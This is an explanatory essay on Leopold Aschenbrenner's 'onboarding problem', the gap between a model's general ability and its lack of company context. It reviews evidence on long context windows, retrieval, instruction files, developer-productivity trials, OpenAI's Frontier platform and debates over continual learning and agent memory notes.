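# Aschenbrenner's Onboarding Problem: AI Models as New Hires Without Context

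## The new-hire comparison and the argument built on it

The onboarding problem is Leopold Aschenbrenner's name for a gap in what AI language models know. A model may have been trained on much of the public internet and still have no information about the company that wants to use it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described this gap in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024, p. 34 of the PDF edition). He thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before, had the "raw smarts" to do a decent part of many people's jobs, but he likened it to a smart new hire who had turned up five minutes ago. The new hire has not read the company's documents or past Slack messages, talked to the team, or spent any time with the internal code. He is not much use yet, though he will be quite useful in a month. Aschenbrenner thought it should be possible to onboard a model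 the same way, for example by letting it read a very large amount of text at once, and that this alone "would be a huge unlock".

### The author and the essay

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released on the same day as the essay, Patel said that Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University as valedictorian at 19. According to the biography in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he researched economic growth at Columbia and at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he says he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, and that the company regarded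 this as leaking sensitive information.

The essay came out on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). By then Aschenbrenner was also launching an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), so he had a financial stake in his forecast. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, reported that the firm's assets passed $20 billion, that it lost roughly two-thirds of its value in July 2026, and that it was investing again within weeks. By November he was exploring plans to rebuild it, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. This history is weak evidence about onboarding, because the fund held data-centre operators, memory chipmakers and power suppliers, reportedly at about four-to-one leverage, and a bet like that can fail whether or not AI models make good colleagues.

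Office work is a small part of the essay, which runs to 165 pages and some 50,000 words according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Aschenbrenner predicts that AI systems will automate AI research and that vastly superhuman systems will soon follow. He then discusses trillion-dollar computing clusters, lax security at the AI companies, rivalry with China and an eventual government AGI project.

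All of that rests on the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, which also contains the new-hire comparison. Aschenbrenner counts factors of ten in "effective compute", meaning the raw computing power used to train a model, scaled up to account for better algorithms. He estimates that it grew by 4.5 to 6 factors of ten between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which he equates with the difference in ability between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expects another three to six factors of ten by the end of 2027. His best guess is about five, a 100,000-fold increase, which he thinks would bring another jump in ability of the same size. By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he calls its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

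### Why a model starts from nothing

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed once people start using it. The weights contain whatever the model has retained from its training text. A company's internal documents were presumably not in that text, so the weights contain nothing about them.

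The company can still put information into the context window, which is the text that a model can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's question, any documents the user attaches and the answer the model has written so far. Models can use this text surprisingly well. A model shown a few invoices in the house style will probably lay out the next one the same way, although its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning. It lasts only as long as the text stays in the window, and a new session begins with the same weights as the last one. The comparison makes the model look better than it is in this respect, because a new hire goes through the first five minutes only once, while a model without any form of memory repeats them every session.

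Context windows grew quickly in the years before the essay. Aschenbrenner cites 2,000 tokens for GPT-3, 32,000 for GPT-4 at its release and more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. His essay would have been too long for GPT-4's window in 2023, but it would have fitted into Gemini's more than ten times over. That capacity is why he saw a very long window as a plausible way to onboard a model.

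### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner files the onboarding problem under "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, as opposed to training a better base model. In his mathematics example, someone who had to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually get it wrong. Until about 2022, people mostly used language models this way. Then they began to have the model write out its steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This improved results on mathematics and reasoning, by his estimate as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute would have.

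His best evidence for unhobbling in general comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's tasks for agents (models that use tools to take a series of actions), the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. The version that OpenAI first released scored 20%, and by mid-2024 the score was close to 40%, all with the same base model. These large gains suggest that GPT-4 had abilities its early users were not getting out of it. But Aschenbrenner credits the gains to further training after the base model, to tools and to the software around the model, and background knowledge about an employer played no part in them.

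Aschenbrenner makes a different argument for context, writing that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant text can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000. His footnote cites a comparison of two Gemini models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Better prediction of a long document is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the model can write a useful memo about the document.

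Aschenbrenner thought models in 2024 were "still incredibly hobbled" and gave five examples. They had no long-term memory. They could not use a computer, apart from a few limited tools. They mostly did not think before answering. They could hold short exchanges but could not go away for a week and come back with a report. And they were mostly not personalised, which for a business meant that they lacked "all the relevant background on your company and your work". The first and last both belong to onboarding, but the distinction between them matters because a company could supply the background through a long context window and still have a model that remembers nothing of yesterday's work.

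Looking ahead, he named three ingredients that would turn the chatbot into what he called an "agent-coworker":

- Onboarding, so that the model has the context which an employee picks up in the first weeks.
- More test-time compute, the computation that a model spends on a task while working on it. GPT-4 could reason coherently for some hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, and he wanted millions, or several months' worth.
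- Computer use, so that the model can join video calls, send email, read shared documents and run the same software as everyone else.

### The argument in four premises

Aschenbrenner does not write the argument out step by step. Put in order, it seems to need four premises:

1. Models are already able enough for much office work.
2. Missing context is a main reason why companies do not use them for it.
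3. Companies can supply the context, for example in a very long context window.
4. With more test-time compute and computer use added, the result by about 2027 is a drop-in remote worker, an agent that can join a company and do a remote employee's job without the company redesigning its work.

For the first premise he relies largely on examinations. GPT-4 outscored the vast majority of high-school students on tests such as the SAT, and he considered the raw intelligence to be "(mostly) there". Exams are an odd guide to office work, though, because an exam question includes all the context the candidate needs. If the onboarding explanation is right, we would expect a model to do brilliantly in exams and poorly in an office. But we would see the same result if exams left out a good deal of what jobs require, such as judging which problem to work on, so the scores are not evidence for one explanation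 over the other. Aschenbrenner himself thought the drop-in worker would probably need a base model somewhat better than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better".

The new-hire comparison is the main support for the second premise. It is persuasive for people. Nobody becomes much cleverer between the first day and the thirtieth, so a new hire's improvement must come from what he has learned about the place. The chapter has no equivalent test for a model, which would compare GPT-4's performance on the same job before and after a proper briefing. Besides reading, a new hire also spends the month trying things, getting some of them wrong and hearing about it from colleagues. If much of his improvement comes from that, giving a model the documents would reproduce only part of the month's benefit.

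Aschenbrenner writes that "much of" the commercial use of AI was waiting for further unhobbling, by which he means removing all five handicaps on his list. Since missing context is only one of the five, it is fair to read him as treating it as a main reason for the delay, but calling it the main reason would go too far.

Aschenbrenner words the third premise cautiously, saying it "seems like it should be possible". Apart from the growth in context windows, his main evidence is that Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from teaching materials in its window. He offers the long window only as an example of how to onboard a model, so his claim would still hold if it worked poorly and some kind of memory worked better.

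The fourth premise is the most demanding because it requires all three ingredients to be developed. Aschenbrenner called computer use perhaps the most straightforward. He was less sure about the reasoning step, and when Patel teased him that by "a while" he meant half a year, he answered that it could take between six months and three years. The chapter gives no separate date for onboarding.

Aschenbrenner's "huge unlock" is the claim that the same model would become far more useful if it had the background, as a new hire does. That could be true even if the model still lost track of its task after an hour of work. People sometimes read the passage as a stronger claim, which he does not make, that context is all a chatbot needs to become an employee. That claim would make the other two ingredients unnecessary, and he spends much more space on test-time compute than on onboarding. Evidence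 that well-briefed models still fail at long projects therefore counts against the stronger claim but has little effect on the modest one.

### The drop-in worker and the "sonic boom"

The three ingredients are supposed to lead to the drop-in remote worker. Situational Awareness describes an agent that goes through onboarding like a human recruit, messages colleagues, submits changes to the company's code and can work alone for the equivalent of several weeks to finish a big project. Companies in 2024 could already get some value out of GPT-4, but they had to rearrange their work around it by deciding which steps to hand over, building software to feed the model the right information, and having someone check the output. Aschenbrenner calls this tedious effort "schlep". An agent that could drop into an employee's place would spare companies most of it, since they already have routines for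 taking on employees.

From this he predicts that if companies take longer to integrate the intermediate models than AI developers need to finish the unhobbling, the drop-in worker will arrive while most firms are still adapting to its predecessors. Much of the value of those earlier models will still be unrealized. The new agent will deliver that value all at once, along with the value of whatever it can do beyond them, so the economic value of AI will jump instead of rising steadily. Aschenbrenner calls this a "sonic boom". In the web version of the chapter he expects the effect, while in the PDF, which he updated on 6 June 2024, he writes only that unhobbling "might lead to" it.

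Aschenbrenner told Patel that he was very bearish on "wrapper" companies, which build products on top of other firms' models, because they were betting on stagnation and the drop-in worker would make their integration work worthless. He also said that an intermediate model would make a software engineer more productive only if the engineer adopted it, while a 2027 model would do the engineering itself. The transition might therefore need "a bit of overkill", meaning models more capable than the tasks require.

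The argument's weak point is onboarding. Someone has to gather the documents, decide which are out of date, give the agent access to the systems and tell it what nobody wrote down, which looks a lot like schlep. If a model can pick up most of the context by itself, from the same accounts a new employee would get, then the drop-in worker is easy to install and the boom is plausible. But if each company has to prepare its records specially, much of the integration work remains, and we should again expect gradual adoption.

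Copying would reduce the work of onboarding. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner points out that an AI company could teach and onboard one automated researcher and then make replicas, perhaps millions of them. It would not have to onboard each one separately, as employers do with human hires. The saving applies only within one organisation, because a replica that has learned how one company works would need onboarding again at the next.

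### His hedges

Although the essay's tone is confident, Aschenbrenner writes that "the error bars are large". Developers might run out of training data before they find a way to learn more from less of it. The long trend of better results from more computing power might break. Or unhobbling might not go as far as he hopes, leaving "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". This last possibility concerns onboarding most directly, because the models could become as intelligent as he predicts and still not do an employee's job. He adds that regulation and social choices could slow adoption in fields such as medicine and law even if the technology works, and that an unexpected breakthrough could make everything happen sooner.

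In the second chapter, he says the last tenth or so of a job may be much harder to automate than the rest. He guessed that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a couple of years at most, with a first version of the automated researcher in 2026 or 2027, then a year or two of "final unhobbling" and fixing remaining problems, and full automation by 2028.

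## Giving a model the company's documents

Aschenbrenner suggested that a company could onboard a model by letting it read. This is easiest to test on knowledge the company has already written down, such as its messages, manuals and code. The company can put these records into the context window, let the model search them when a question comes up, or load a short instruction file at the start of every session. All three methods rely on in-context learning, so the model needs the text again in each new session.

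### Filling the context window

The most direct method is to give the model all of the company's records. Software exports them as text and places them before the user's request, so nobody has to guess in advance what will be relevant. If an email from March explains an odd figure in a June spreadsheet, both are in the context window and the model may connect them.

Companies can write enough to fill a model's context window quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 employees each send 40 chat messages a day, averaging 30 tokens per message. That makes 60,000 tokens a day, which would fill a one-million-token window in about 17 working days, before anyone added documents or code. Aschenbrenner's new hire became useful after a month, but this window would not hold a month of chat. A year of chat would come to about 15 million tokens.

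Leading models still normally have context windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's 2026 specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists that size for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and 200,000 tokens for the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro already offered a million tokens in 2024, so these models have not continued the rapid growth that Aschenbrenner cited.

Reading a full window is also expensive. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, and an agent rereads the whole window at every step, so forty steps with a nearly full window would cost about $400. Caching lowers the cost by keeping text that the model has already processed ready for reuse. Anthropic charges $12.50 to store a million tokens for five minutes and $0.25 for each later reading, so the same forty steps would cost about $22 if they followed one another quickly. The newer model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is a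 fifth cheaper. Spending that much is reasonable for help with a large contract, but not for finding the expenses form.

The context window must also hold the agent's own work, including the files it opens and the answer it writes, so a company cannot fill all of it with records. New hires don't read every old message either, but the method loses its main attraction once somebody has to choose which records to include.

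### What Gemini learned from a Kalamang grammar

Even if the records fit in the context window, the model still has to learn from them. Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a model can do this was Gemini 1.5 Pro's translation of Kalamang. The reference materials included a 500-page grammar, which mixes explanations of the language with more than a thousand example sentences and their English translations. A human student would presumably learn from both the explanations and the examples.

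In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one Aschenbrenner cited, either the whole grammar, only its translated examples, or only its explanations. They had it translate 100 test sentences and scored the results with chrF++, where a higher score means a translation's characters and words overlap more with a reference translation.

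| Text in the window | Approximate length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole grammar | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

For translation into English, the examples alone did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. Most of that gap closed when the researchers laid out the example sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss under each, which raised the examples' score to 33.7. Scores also rose with the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. This would account for the explanations doing better than nothing, since they contain Kalamang words too.

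Aschenbrenner was right that a model can use a text that was not in its training data, and tripling the score is a real gain. But Gemini seems to have relied mostly on the grammar's translated examples rather than its explanations. This suggests that a model may learn more from fifty good proposals from last year than from the company's handbook on writing them.

That finding is limited evidence, because the model is from 2024, the book was written for linguists and translation may be an unusual task. Aycock and colleagues say that their results do not show that models cannot understand books. When they gave Gemini the examples with a long, standardised list of grammatical features instead of the book's explanations, it became slightly better at telling correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

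The experiment is also a modest test of what happens as the context window fills. Across the three versions of the book, the length of the text had no significant relationship with the quality of the translation. The extra 80,000 words of explanation did little harm, but they cost money and barely improved the translations. Aycock and colleagues offer a partial explanation from earlier research, which found that models get worse at picking out a relevant passage as the text around it grows. Their longest prompts were far short of a million tokens, so a company that filled the whole window would be going well beyond what they tested.

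### Searching the records

A company can avoid most of this expense by fetching only the records relevant to each question. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the software finds passages with similar wording or meaning, copies the best matches into the context window and prompts the model to answer from them. An agent can also run the searches itself, read the results and search again with better terms.

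Aycock and colleagues also tried a simple form of this. For each word in a test sentence, they retrieved five example sentences containing similar words. The resulting prompts averaged about 800 words, less than a hundredth of the length of the whole grammar book. With these prompts, Gemini scored 38.9 when translating into Kalamang, better than with the entire book, and 33.4 when translating into English, about one point worse.

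Search is cheap to run, since five thousand tokens of results would cost four cents at Fable 5.2's price. Most of the expense comes before the search, in connecting the company's systems to the index, keeping the index up to date and making sure that an agent working for a junior analyst cannot read the board's email.

Search depends on knowing what to look for. For example, an agent has to quote a customer a price for renewing a contract. It finds the price list and writes a sensible quote. But last spring the sales director promised this customer the old price, in a message that mentions neither "renewal" nor "price list". The promise is in the records, but nothing in the task prompts the agent to search for it. A colleague who was there last spring would remember. A long context window would handle this case better, as long as the message was among those that fit.

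### Instruction files

An instruction file is meant to give the agent such information. It is a short text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that programmers keep in a project's repository (the shared folder that holds its code). The agent's software loads the file at the start of each session. The file typically describes how the project is organised, which commands run the tests and what style the code should follow. More than 60,000 public repositories contain one. If onboarding mostly requires a good briefing, these files should help.

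Instruction files mostly don't help coding agents complete programming tasks, at least on the measure used by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. The researchers assembled 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, which averaged 641 words. They added 300 tasks from a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no such files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task without a file and with one generated by an AI model. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own files. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests.

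The AI-generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and by 2% on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. The developers' files also raised costs, for example from $1.15 to $1.30 per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

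The agents did act on the instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. Agents given a file also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the higher cost. Including an overview of the project didn't help, since agents still took about as many steps to reach the right file, presumably because searching the code already worked well enough. One small model kept looking for the instruction file and rereading it, although the text was already in its context window.

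This is a fairly narrow test of onboarding, and two features of its design made a briefing less useful than it would be in an office. Every agent could read the project's code, with or without a file, so the files often repeated what the agent could already read. Many of the original task descriptions were vague, so the researchers had an AI model rewrite them with precise specifications and expected behaviour, which a new employee would normally have to ask colleagues about. The tests also could not show whether the code followed the team's unwritten preferences, which are a good part of what a new programmer learns in the first month.

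Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the agent cannot find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. This is sensible, but someone who knows the project has to work out what is missing and write it down. Using stronger models to write the files did not reliably help. It improved the results of two weaker models by 2% on the benchmark but worsened them by 3% on the new tasks.

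### What nobody wrote down

Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, things they know but have not written down. A model cannot get this knowledge from its context window or a search until somebody records it.

The most relevant evidence comes from a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

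The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including undocumented knowledge of the code. One developer said that the AI often acted like a new contributor to the project, which is close to Aschenbrenner's comparison, and that it did not pick the right place to make changes. Another knew what data the program would handle in practice, and therefore why a certain line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. The model had no access to this information, and the developer found it very hard to supply as context.

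The results fit this explanation, since a newcomer's help is worth more to someone who is also new to the problem. AI slowed the developers more on the kinds of task they knew best, and several found it useful on unfamiliar tasks. One estimated that it saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project.

But we can't tell from the trial how much of the 19% was due to tacit knowledge. The evidence is mainly what developers said, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading too much into any single factor. The other likely causes were the developers' excessive faith in the tools, their own expertise, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. Some of these are hard to separate from missing context. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, which would overflow a million-token window even at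 one token per line. Some of the information the AI seemed to lack may have been in files it never opened.

The 19% figure is also out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

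METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. METR still thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before.

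If so, missing tacit knowledge was a smaller barrier than the first trial suggested. The tools probably got better at working without it, and the developers probably got better at choosing what to give them. It seems unlikely that the developers spent the intervening months writing down everything they knew. The data can't confirm this explanation. The new recruits' projects included smaller and less mature ones, where there should be less unwritten history and AI should help more, yet their estimated gain was smaller. That difference could easily be an accident, because the selection effects are so large.

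### OpenAI Frontier and the remaining integration work

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for running AI agents inside large companies, and promised that it would give the agents "shared context, onboarding, hands-on learning with feedback" (OpenAI, 2026). Frontier connects a company's databases, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications so that every agent can draw on the same information. It also gives each agent its own identity and permissions (Axios, *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*, 2026). Early customers included HP, Oracle, State Farm and Uber.

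OpenAI's diagnosis is close to Aschenbrenner's. OpenAI says companies are held back by how they build and run agents, not by the models' intelligence. It says many agent products fail because they lack context, since data is scattered across systems, permissions are complicated and every connection becomes a separate project. This view should be discounted a little, because OpenAI sells both the models and the remedy and so has good reason to say the models are fine. Its best example is a manufacturer whose engineers spent nearly half their time tracing failed hardware tests. OpenAI reports that agents that could read the logs, internal documents and code cut the time needed to find a cause from about four hours to minutes.

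Connecting the systems was only part of the job. OpenAI offered to send its own engineers to work with customers' staff. Less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) announced multi-year partnerships with four consultancies, Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. According to the announcement, customers would also need "leadership alignment, workflow redesign, integration across systems and data", and help getting staff to use the result. OpenAI would presumably have preferred to sell a product customers could install themselves, so this admission is more credible than the sales pitch.

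A new employee also needs accounts and permissions, but companies do not redesign their workflows each time they hire an accountant. By definition, a drop-in remote worker would not require a redesign either, so Frontier's agents, which did require one when they went on sale, were not yet drop-in remote workers.

Other companies were spending on the same problem. In July, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's deployment business was making its second acquisition since May. In August, TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* described a $1 billion plan by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to place thousands of engineers with customers. This spending may reflect growing demand as much as the difficulty of each installation. By the end of June, for example, HP was extending Frontier to customer service, software development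 and internal operations, according to *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Frontier makes a gradual rise in AI's economic value more likely, though it does not refute Aschenbrenner's prediction of a "sonic boom". He expected the models before the drop-in worker to need "tons of schlep", and Frontier's agents may be among those models. But a company that has already connected its systems and sorted out its permissions can switch to a better model without redoing that work, so it would get much of the benefit of each new model as it came out. The boom would then be confined mostly to companies that had put off the work, and would happen only if a later agent could learn their systems through an ordinary employee's accounts, without a team of engineers to connect it.

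## Learning on the job after the first day

A new hire who has read everything on the shared drive still has to learn by doing the work and being corrected. A model that has only read the documents has missed that part of onboarding. It lacks continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after people have started using it.

### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, made this case a year after interviewing Aschenbrenner. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast to rewrite automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him draft essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. His main complaint was that they did not get better. He could keep rewording the instructions, but he could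 not give general feedback and watch the model improve, as his human editors had. Patel thinks people are useful at work more because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise than because of their raw intelligence.

Patel compares teaching a model with teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, and Patel says that users have no other way to teach a model.

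Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he drafts an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result, and the next suggestions improve. By the end of the session, that understanding of his style is gone. Summaries only partly solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses a long session into a summary to keep working, and Patel found that it would often undo a hard-won improvement they had made together because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even worse outside programming, where less of the work is text.

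Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away if AI progress had stopped in June 2025. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. His test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

This is one user's experience with 2025 models, on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. But Patel wanted to use the models and didn't need a legal department's approval, and his tasks required no access to complicated systems. Slow adoption and poor integration therefore do not explain his results.

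In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel added an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replied that it would not be worthwhile to build a training process for one laboratory's slides, and then another for the next small task. A person learns each of these tasks from a short explanation or by trying it.

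He also expected progress to be gradual. AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but human-level ability might take another five to ten years. He expected continual learning to develop like in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving.

Aschenbrenner had noticed part of the problem. In a footnote on page 28 of the PDF, he writes that models lack a way to distil in-context learning "back to the weights". He also lists the lack of long-term memory among their handicaps. He and Patel disagree mainly about how long the problem will take to fix. Aschenbrenner thought developers would probably fix it, along with several others, by about 2027, while Patel thinks it could hold models back into the 2030s.

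### The replies

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agreed that nobody had solved continual learning but thought models could transform the economy without it. He thought people would build their work around what the models can do, rather than give up on them because they fit badly into jobs designed for humans.

Mowshowitz also thought that Patel had hardly begun to try. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save good examples and load them at the start of every session. If the agent keeps undoing an optimisation, a comment in the code can explain why the optimisation is there, although Mowshowitz did not know whether that worked yet. He also doubted the saxophone example, since a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions and use tools, and the user can send in the same student, in the same mental state,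 as many times as he likes. Training people is also expensive, since in many jobs a new employee costs more than he brings in for years, and few companies have put comparable effort into an AI system.

The advice about examples fits the Kalamang experiment, in which translated sentences helped Gemini more than explanations did. But Patel would have to choose the examples and notice which comments were missing, which his editors do for themselves. Mowshowitz makes a good case that AI can be transformative, but a weaker one for the drop-in remote worker, which companies are supposed to be able to use without building their work around it.

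The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, questioned whether human learning is so different in kind from how models learn. He thinks people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a good score. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree and says models are improving at both.

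In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel put the video-editor example to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that two kinds of learning that models already have "may just be enough". The first is training on a broad range of tasks, which gives them general skills. The second is in-context learning, which he said works roughly like a person's on-the-job learning but is "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He was not sure the two would be enough, and he saw a good chance of solving continual learning as well within a year or two.

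Amodei said one way for models to learn on the job is to make the context longer, which he considers an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer texts and then find enough chip memory to run them. Patel objected that context lengths had barely grown for about two years and that users saw models get worse as the context filled up. Amodei replied that models may get worse in this way when a company trains them on short contexts and then offers them with long ones.

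He also pointed to programming, where he rarely heard complaints that the model had not worked at the company for a year. The model reads the code and learns in minutes what might take an engineer months. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a memory. This seems right, since a video editor's knowledge of what the audience likes is not stored in files the model could read.

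Amodei guessed there was about an even chance that within one to three years an AI editor would match a human with six months' experience. If a million tokens equal a week of learning, six months would take about 26 million. That is far more than today's context windows hold, so for now a model has to keep most of what it learns outside the window.

### Notes and weight updates

The two main places are text files and the model's weights. In the previous section's example, an agent quoted a customer the standard renewal price because it did not know that the sales director had promised the old one. Suppose a colleague now corrects the quote. With memory notes, the lesson would survive like this:

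1. The agent writes a note saying that this customer keeps the old price until next June, and where the promise is recorded.
2. Its software stores the note in a folder that outlasts the session.
3. When the customer comes up again, the agent finds the note through an index or a search and reads it into the context window.
4. Next June, the agent revises the note or retires it.

The weights stay the same throughout.

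A weight update takes longer:

1. The company collects requests, the agent's answers and its colleagues' corrections.
2. Developers turn these into training data, for example by pairing each request with the corrected quote, or by scoring the answers for reinforcement learning.
3. A training run adjusts the weights slightly so that the better answers become more probable. A cheaper variant, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small additional set.
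4. The developers check that the new version has not become worse at other things, and put it to use.

Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects continual learning to begin in a crude form, with training runs every week and later every day on data that includes real work. In June 2025 he gave a 50% chance of such flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

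Notes are far cheaper to make than weight updates. An agent can write one in seconds, although the company pays for the tokens whenever an agent reads it. A weight update requires a training run and leaves the company with its own version of the model to test and maintain, but the lesson then takes up no space in the context window. Notes are also easier to inspect and correct. A manager can open the file and change a customer's price, but nobody can search billions of weights for that price and be sure of having removed it.

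Both note-taking and further training can fail to prevent forgetting. An agent with notes may not find the right one, or may have left out the detail that mattered. Training on new material can overwrite older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Weight updates should transfer to new tasks better than written notes do, because training can improve a skill that nobody knows how to put into words. A note about one customer's price doesn't help with the next customer. But while a person can learn from a single correction, models learn little from each attempt, as Greenblatt points out, and an office may produce only a handful of corrections a day.

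### What Anthropic found about notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes several experiments with notes. Anthropic defines memory as what an agent learns from experience and keeps between sessions, so the experiments exclude weight updates.

One of them bears directly on Patel's complaint about feedback. It uses Continual Learning Bench, in which an agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer the agent receives the correct one and may write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only the folder of notes carries over. Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, gives the average scores:

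| Model | Score with memory | Score without memory | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.838 | 0.655 | 0.183 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.833 | 0.644 | 0.189 |

Older models made poorer use of the same folder, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiments. Sonnet 4.6 filled it with unchecked guesses and read it before answering less than half the time. Its score nearly doubled when the researchers told it to read the notes first and test its guesses about what had gone wrong. Sonnet 5 read its notes unprompted nine times out of ten. Opus 5 was the first to record a rule along with the evidence for it. Stricter instructions could backfire. When the researchers told Opus 5 to record only its failures, it lost most of the benefit of memory.

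So models can now learn from correction across sessions, which Patel said in 2025 they could not do. The benchmark makes this easy, though, by supplying the correct answer after every question. Feedback at work is more likely to be late and vague, as when a human editor hears a week later that the middle of a piece felt slow.

Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which badges mark the player's progress. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file at the top, and had won four badges. Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character. These files went out of date as the game moved on, and the model spent more and more time on filing. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without moving in the game. Fable 5 recorded plans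 and tested rules, and left out anything the screen would show, such as its money and position. For example, after seven failed attempts to catch a very easy Pokémon, it noted that changing the timing of the button presses had worked.

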